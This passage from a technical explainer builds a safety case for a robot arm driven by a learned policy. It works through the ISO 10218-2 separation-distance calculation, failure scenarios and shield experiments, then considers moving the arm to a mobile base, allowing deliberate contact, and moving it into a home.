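| Stopping time from top speed, with even braking | 0.3 s |
| Stopping time from reduced speed | 0.1 s |
| Allowances for reach and measurement error | 0.3 m |
| Parts | Blunt, up to 2 kg and 10 cm long |

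### Scope and components

The larger system has to include the arm, the people near it, and the parts it carries. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) similarly defines a robot application, counting the workpieces and the task program as part of the machine. The main bound is that the arm must be still before anyone can touch it.

| F3269 component | Device or function in the cell |
|---|---|
| Unassured function | The learned policy, its camera and its computer |
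| Input manager | Safety-controller logic that checks two overhead 3D scanners and the arm's joint sensors |
| Safety monitor | Safety-controller logic that compares the distance to the nearest person with the distance the arm needs |
| Recovery functions | A speed limiter that slows the arm to 0.25 m/s, and a controlled stop |
| Switch | The safety-rated link that passes one command to the motor drives |

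The policy runs on its own computer and has no other route to the motors. The safety controller, scanners, drives and brakes must reach the performance level that ISO 10218 requires.

The speed limiter is a kind of safety filter, because the arm keeps following the policy's path while it slows down. The limiter's output therefore has to be safe whatever the policy commands. This is fairly easy to show here, because the limiter caps the speed of every part of the arm and separate position limits keep the arm inside its work area.

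### Calculating the separation distance

The formula for the distance between a person and a moving robot used to be in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how ISO absorbed that specification into ISO 10218-2. The separation distance is now in Annex L, which is a binding part of the standard. In its simple form, with constant speeds, the formula is

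S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| S_r | Distance the arm moves during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| S_s | Distance the arm moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125 m |
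| C | How far a person can reach in before the scanner detects them | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.07 m | 0.07 m |
| Z_r | Error in the arm's measured position | 0.03 m | 0.03 m |
| S | Separation distance | **1.19 m** | **about 0.66 m** |

At full speed, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm only 0.25. Braking harder therefore helps mainly by giving the person less time to walk.

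The result depends heavily on the sensor. With the low laser scanner from the earlier example, C would be 1.08 metres instead of 0.20 and the full-speed distance would be 2.07 metres, so this cell has 3D scanners overhead. It is reasonable to assume that safety-rated ones exist. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers have begun to offer certified systems that track people in real time, following a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices.

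The distance also depends on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same formula for a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s and gets 0.35 metres. It assumes that people approach at only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. At 1.6 m/s, the distance would be 0.53 metres. An integrator who uses the lower speed needs evidence that nobody can walk up to the cell faster than that.

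### Slowing down before stopping

A cell with one threshold would stop the arm whenever someone came within 1.19 metres, so a worker replacing a bin at 0.9 metres would interrupt the sorting each time. At reduced speed the arm needs only 0.66 metres of separation, so it could keep sorting slowly while the worker changes the bin.

The arm has to start slowing when the gap is 1.45 metres, which this design rounds up to 1.5. Starting to slow at 1.19 metres and stopping at 0.66 would be too late, because an arm at full speed already has to begin a complete stop at 1.19 metres, and the gap shrinks by another (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.1 = 0.26 metres during the reaction time.

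The arm then takes 0.225 seconds to brake to 0.25 m/s, and the gap shrinks by another 0.50 metres. By then the person is about 0.74 metres away, just outside the distance for a stop.

The monitor recalculates the required distance as the arm's speed changes, and triggers a stop whenever the gap is smaller than that distance. If the drives fail to slow the arm on command, the monitor will therefore trigger a stop at 1.19 metres.

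| Recovery | Latest point at which it can start | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down to 0.25 m/s | 1.45 m | The scanners detect the person and the drives obey the speed limit |
| Stop from 1.0 m/s | 1.19 m | The scanners detect the person and the brakes can stop the heaviest permitted part |
| Stop from 0.25 m/s | 0.66 m | The same as for a stop from full speed |

These distances also determine how the arm may start. If someone is standing 1 metre away when an operator switches on the policy, they are too close for full speed but not for reduced speed, so the safety controller should let the arm start slowly. If the person is closer than 0.66 metres, the arm should not start. To avoid rapid switching between speeds, the arm returns to full speed only when everyone is at least 1.8 metres away.

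Some cells slow the arm gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm's speed falls linearly from full speed at the outer edge to a monitored stop at the inner one. This is smoother than a single step, but engineers have to check the separation distance at every speed in that range, including the delay before the arm responds.

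### A person enters while the policy commands full speed

Suppose a worker walks straight towards the arm while the policy keeps commanding 1.0 m/s in the worker's direction:

| Time after the worker crosses 1.5 m | Gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 1.24 m | The arm starts to brake |
| 0.33 s | 0.74 m | The arm reaches 0.25 m/s |
| 0.37 s | 0.66 m | The monitor orders a stop |
| 0.57 s | 0.30 m | The arm is standing still |

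The monitor handles this case, and the arm stops with the whole allowance left. The policy's command has no effect after the first tenth of a second. During that tenth, an assured limit has to hold the arm to 1.0 m/s, or the policy could speed it up before the brakes act.

The result depends on the worker walking. If someone ran at 3 m/s, the monitor would trigger a full stop almost at once, but the arm would come to rest with only 5 centimetres left. That could be too little to cover an outstretched hand or scanner error. Barriers that force people to turn before they reach the cell would make a running approach less likely.

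### Something partly blocks a scanner

Dirt on a scanner's window is the easier problem, because the scanner's self-test should detect it and stop the arm. A stack of crates left 2.5 metres from the arm is harder. The scanner works properly and reports an object outside the slow-down distance, but it cannot detect anyone behind the crates.

If the hidden area extends to within 0.8 metres of the arm, a worker could walk that close before the scanner detects them, while the arm is still at full speed. Even with the threshold and brakes working as designed, the arm would slow only to about 0.2 m/s before it hit the worker.

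The outcome therefore depends on the monitor's inputs. The second scanner, on the opposite side, should cover the hidden area. The input manager should also have a record of which parts of the floor each scanner normally covers, and treat any part that neither can currently measure as occupied by a person. The monitor could still miss a person behind the crates if the second scanner wrongly reported that area as empty, because the first scanner cannot check it.

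Under this rule, crates left in the wrong place could slow the arm for a whole shift, and as with other false activations, workers may look for a way around the monitor. Painted lines showing where to leave crates would prevent much of this problem.

### The policy picks up a sharp part

Now suppose that, because of a supplier's mistake, the tray contains a sharp-edged bracket 50 centimetres long. Under the policy's control, the arm grips the bracket by one end and carries it at 0.25 m/s towards a worker who is walking up to the cell.

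The monitor correctly triggers a stop at 0.66 metres. But it calculates that distance for parts up to 10 centimetres long, and the bracket sticks out 40 centimetres further. When the arm comes to rest, the monitor's calculated gap is 0.30 metres, so the worker has already touched the edge. Even a stationary bracket can cut someone who walks into it. The monitor does not measure the part's length or sharpness, so it never detects the hazard.

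Slow movement does not make the bracket safe either. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, list limits on the energy of a contact. For a hand struck by an edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away, but only 0.02 joules if the arm traps it against something. Their test arm has an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact. At 0.25 m/s its energy is

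½ × 4.26 × 0.25² ≈ 0.13 J

This is within the limit for a free hand but more than six times the limit for a trapped one. To meet the limit for a trapped hand, the arm would have to move at less than 0.1 m/s. Thumm and colleagues also point out that ISO's reduced-speed mode, which treats contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, is meant only for blunt robots, and that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even in this mode.

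The best remedy is to keep such parts away from the arm. A simple gauge before the tray could reject anything longer than 10 centimetres, and the factory could sort sharp parts behind a fence. Neither measure requires the policy to recognise a sharp edge. If the factory cannot control what goes into the tray, the safety case has to rely on the policy or on an assured sensor that can inspect each part.

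### Experiments with verified shields on real arms

Researchers have tested more capable monitors, often called shields, on real arms near people. Thumm and colleagues' shield, SARA, works in short cycles:

1. It plans a small step of the intended movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre.
2. It calculates everywhere the arm could be during that time, and everywhere each part of a person's body could be if it moved at up to 1.6 m/s.
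3. If the two could meet, it checks whether the arm might trap the person or whether the person would be free to move away.
4. It allows the step only if the arm's energy would be below the limit for that kind of contact. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop. Unlike the monitor in the sorting cell, the shield allows contact that is gentle enough.

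Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have got along its path under different safety methods. The results for a blunt tool were:

| Method | Share of the unprotected arm's progress |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
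| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA | 92.6% |

On a real arm, SARA achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. A simple stop zone performed so badly because people were constantly working beside the arm. It would reduce performance much less in a cell that people visit a few times an hour.

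The team also took 100 force measurements of trapping contacts, covering four tool shapes and five parts of the body, and none exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand, so the measurements are good evidence that the shield limits energy correctly when given that position, but they do not test how well it detects people. The proof also assumes that nobody deliberately moves into a harmful contact, so it would not cover the worker who walks into the bracket.

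Parma and colleagues tried to avoid contact altogether. They tested a filter on a ceiling-mounted UR10e arm, with a camera that tracked 18 points on the person's body and a radar as a second check. The filter uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm during a stop. It can slow the arm or let it move slightly off its path. In a 15,000-second simulation, the arm completed 789 laps of its task, compared with 41 under a conventional speed limiter. A version free to swerve completed 994, but it reached only 63% of its target points and swung into the worker's space.

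In the tests on the real arm, the gap sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person. This happened when the person moved quickly, because the arm could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee holds only if the person's movement fits the prediction. They suggest a larger allowance, which would also reduce the number of extra laps.

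The filter also failed to find a command in time in 0.0004% of its cycles, and the arm then repeated the previous command. At 500 cycles a second, this happens about once every eight minutes. A certified version would need either a proof that repeating the command is safe or a stop that takes over instead.

In both experiments the arm followed a set pick-and-place path, so neither shows how a shield handles the more unusual commands a learned policy might send. *X-Safe* (2026) protects learned policies on robot arms, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to nearly static surroundings, which excludes people walking up to a cell.

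For the sorting cell, a sensible compromise is to add a predictive filter and keep the conventional stop as a backup. The filter could reduce the number of stops, and the conventional stop would still be in place if the filter's prediction were wrong.

### Putting the arm on a mobile base

Suppose the factory mounts the same arm on a base that drives at 1.0 m/s and takes 1 second to stop. In the worst case, the base and the arm both move towards the person, at 2.0 m/s in total. The separation distance becomes

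(1.6 × 1.1) + (2.0 × 0.1) + (0.15 + 0.50) + 0.3 = 2.91 m

The formula still applies when the robot leaves the cell, but the case built around it does not. The robot can no longer use the overhead scanners, so it has to carry its own, and the areas hidden from them change as it moves. ISO 10218-2 does not cover mobility hazards when an arm is on a mobile platform, so the integrator would need another standard for those.

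The calculation is less certain for legged robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and its position in its stride. The study therefore uses the longest measured stopping time and describes the result as a bounded value, not a certified separation.

The right recovery action can also change with the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a self-driving taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because it misjudged the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still. A mobile robot that drives to a parking place after every fault could also drag someone caught under it.

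### Allowing deliberate contact

If the arm has to hand parts to workers or guide their hands, a rule that stops it before contact prevents it from doing its job. The monitor has to limit the contact force instead.

*ContactRL* (2025) does this for a learned policy by placing a shield between the policy and the robot. The shield limits the kinetic energy of the end of the arm so that the contact force stays below 50 newtons. How much energy is safe depends on what the arm touches. For a simple spring-like contact with stiffness K, the energy that produces a force F is

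E = F² / 2K

A contact force of 50 newtons corresponds to 0.25 joules if the body part has a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, but only 0.0125 joules if the stiffness is 100 newtons per millimetre. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms could move at 0.35 m/s in the first case but only 0.08 m/s in the second. Engineers should assume contact with the stiffest part of the body the arm could touch.

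An energy limit also does not prevent squeezing. An arm pressed against someone has no kinetic energy once it stops, but its motors can keep pushing. The cell would also need an assured limit on motor force and a recovery action that releases the person. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not. Those measurements would replace the separation distance as the main evidence.

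### Moving the cell into a home

Moving the arm into a home would violate more of the assumptions than either of the other changes. In a kitchen 2.5 metres wide, anyone cooking beside the arm would nearly always be within 1.5 metres of it and often within 0.66. The arm would be slow or stopped most of the time, so its developer would probably have to allow contact and deal with the resulting problems.

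The factory can train its workers and keep visitors out, but a home may have a toddler on the floor or a guest who has never seen the robot. ISO 10218-2 excludes household products and places where the public has access, so the developer could not simply apply the standard's limits to people in a home.

In a home, the objects the arm handles cause the most trouble. The factory could protect its workers from the sharp bracket by controlling what went into the tray, but a family will not check every object before putting it on the counter, and a kitchen contains knives, glass and boiling water. The developer would have to restrict the arm to a fixed set of harmless objects, perhaps with a gripper that fits nothing else, or show that the policy itself handles dangerous ones safely.
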